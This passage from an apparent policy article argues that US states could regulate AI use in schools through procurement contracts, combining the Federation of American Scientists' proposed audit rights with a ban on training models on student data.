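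Congress has shown little sign of passing the bills it already has, but states could do a good deal by changing how schools buy software. The Federation of American Scientists points out that states already have authority over school contracts. They could write model clauses, require districts to use them and make technology funding depend on it. The Federation's proposed clauses include a right to independent audits, which is stronger than anything in the Standard. But they are weaker on training, because they would allow it on student data with parents' consent, while the Standard bans it outright. A state could combine the Federation's audit right with the Standard's ban.

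Federal law would also be less likely to pre-empt state purchasing rules than most state AI laws, because the White House's framework exempts states' rules for how public bodies use AI. A state that required every school vendor to accept a ban on training would act as a customer as well as a regulator. Google could still refuse, but it would lose a whole state's schools instead of one district's.
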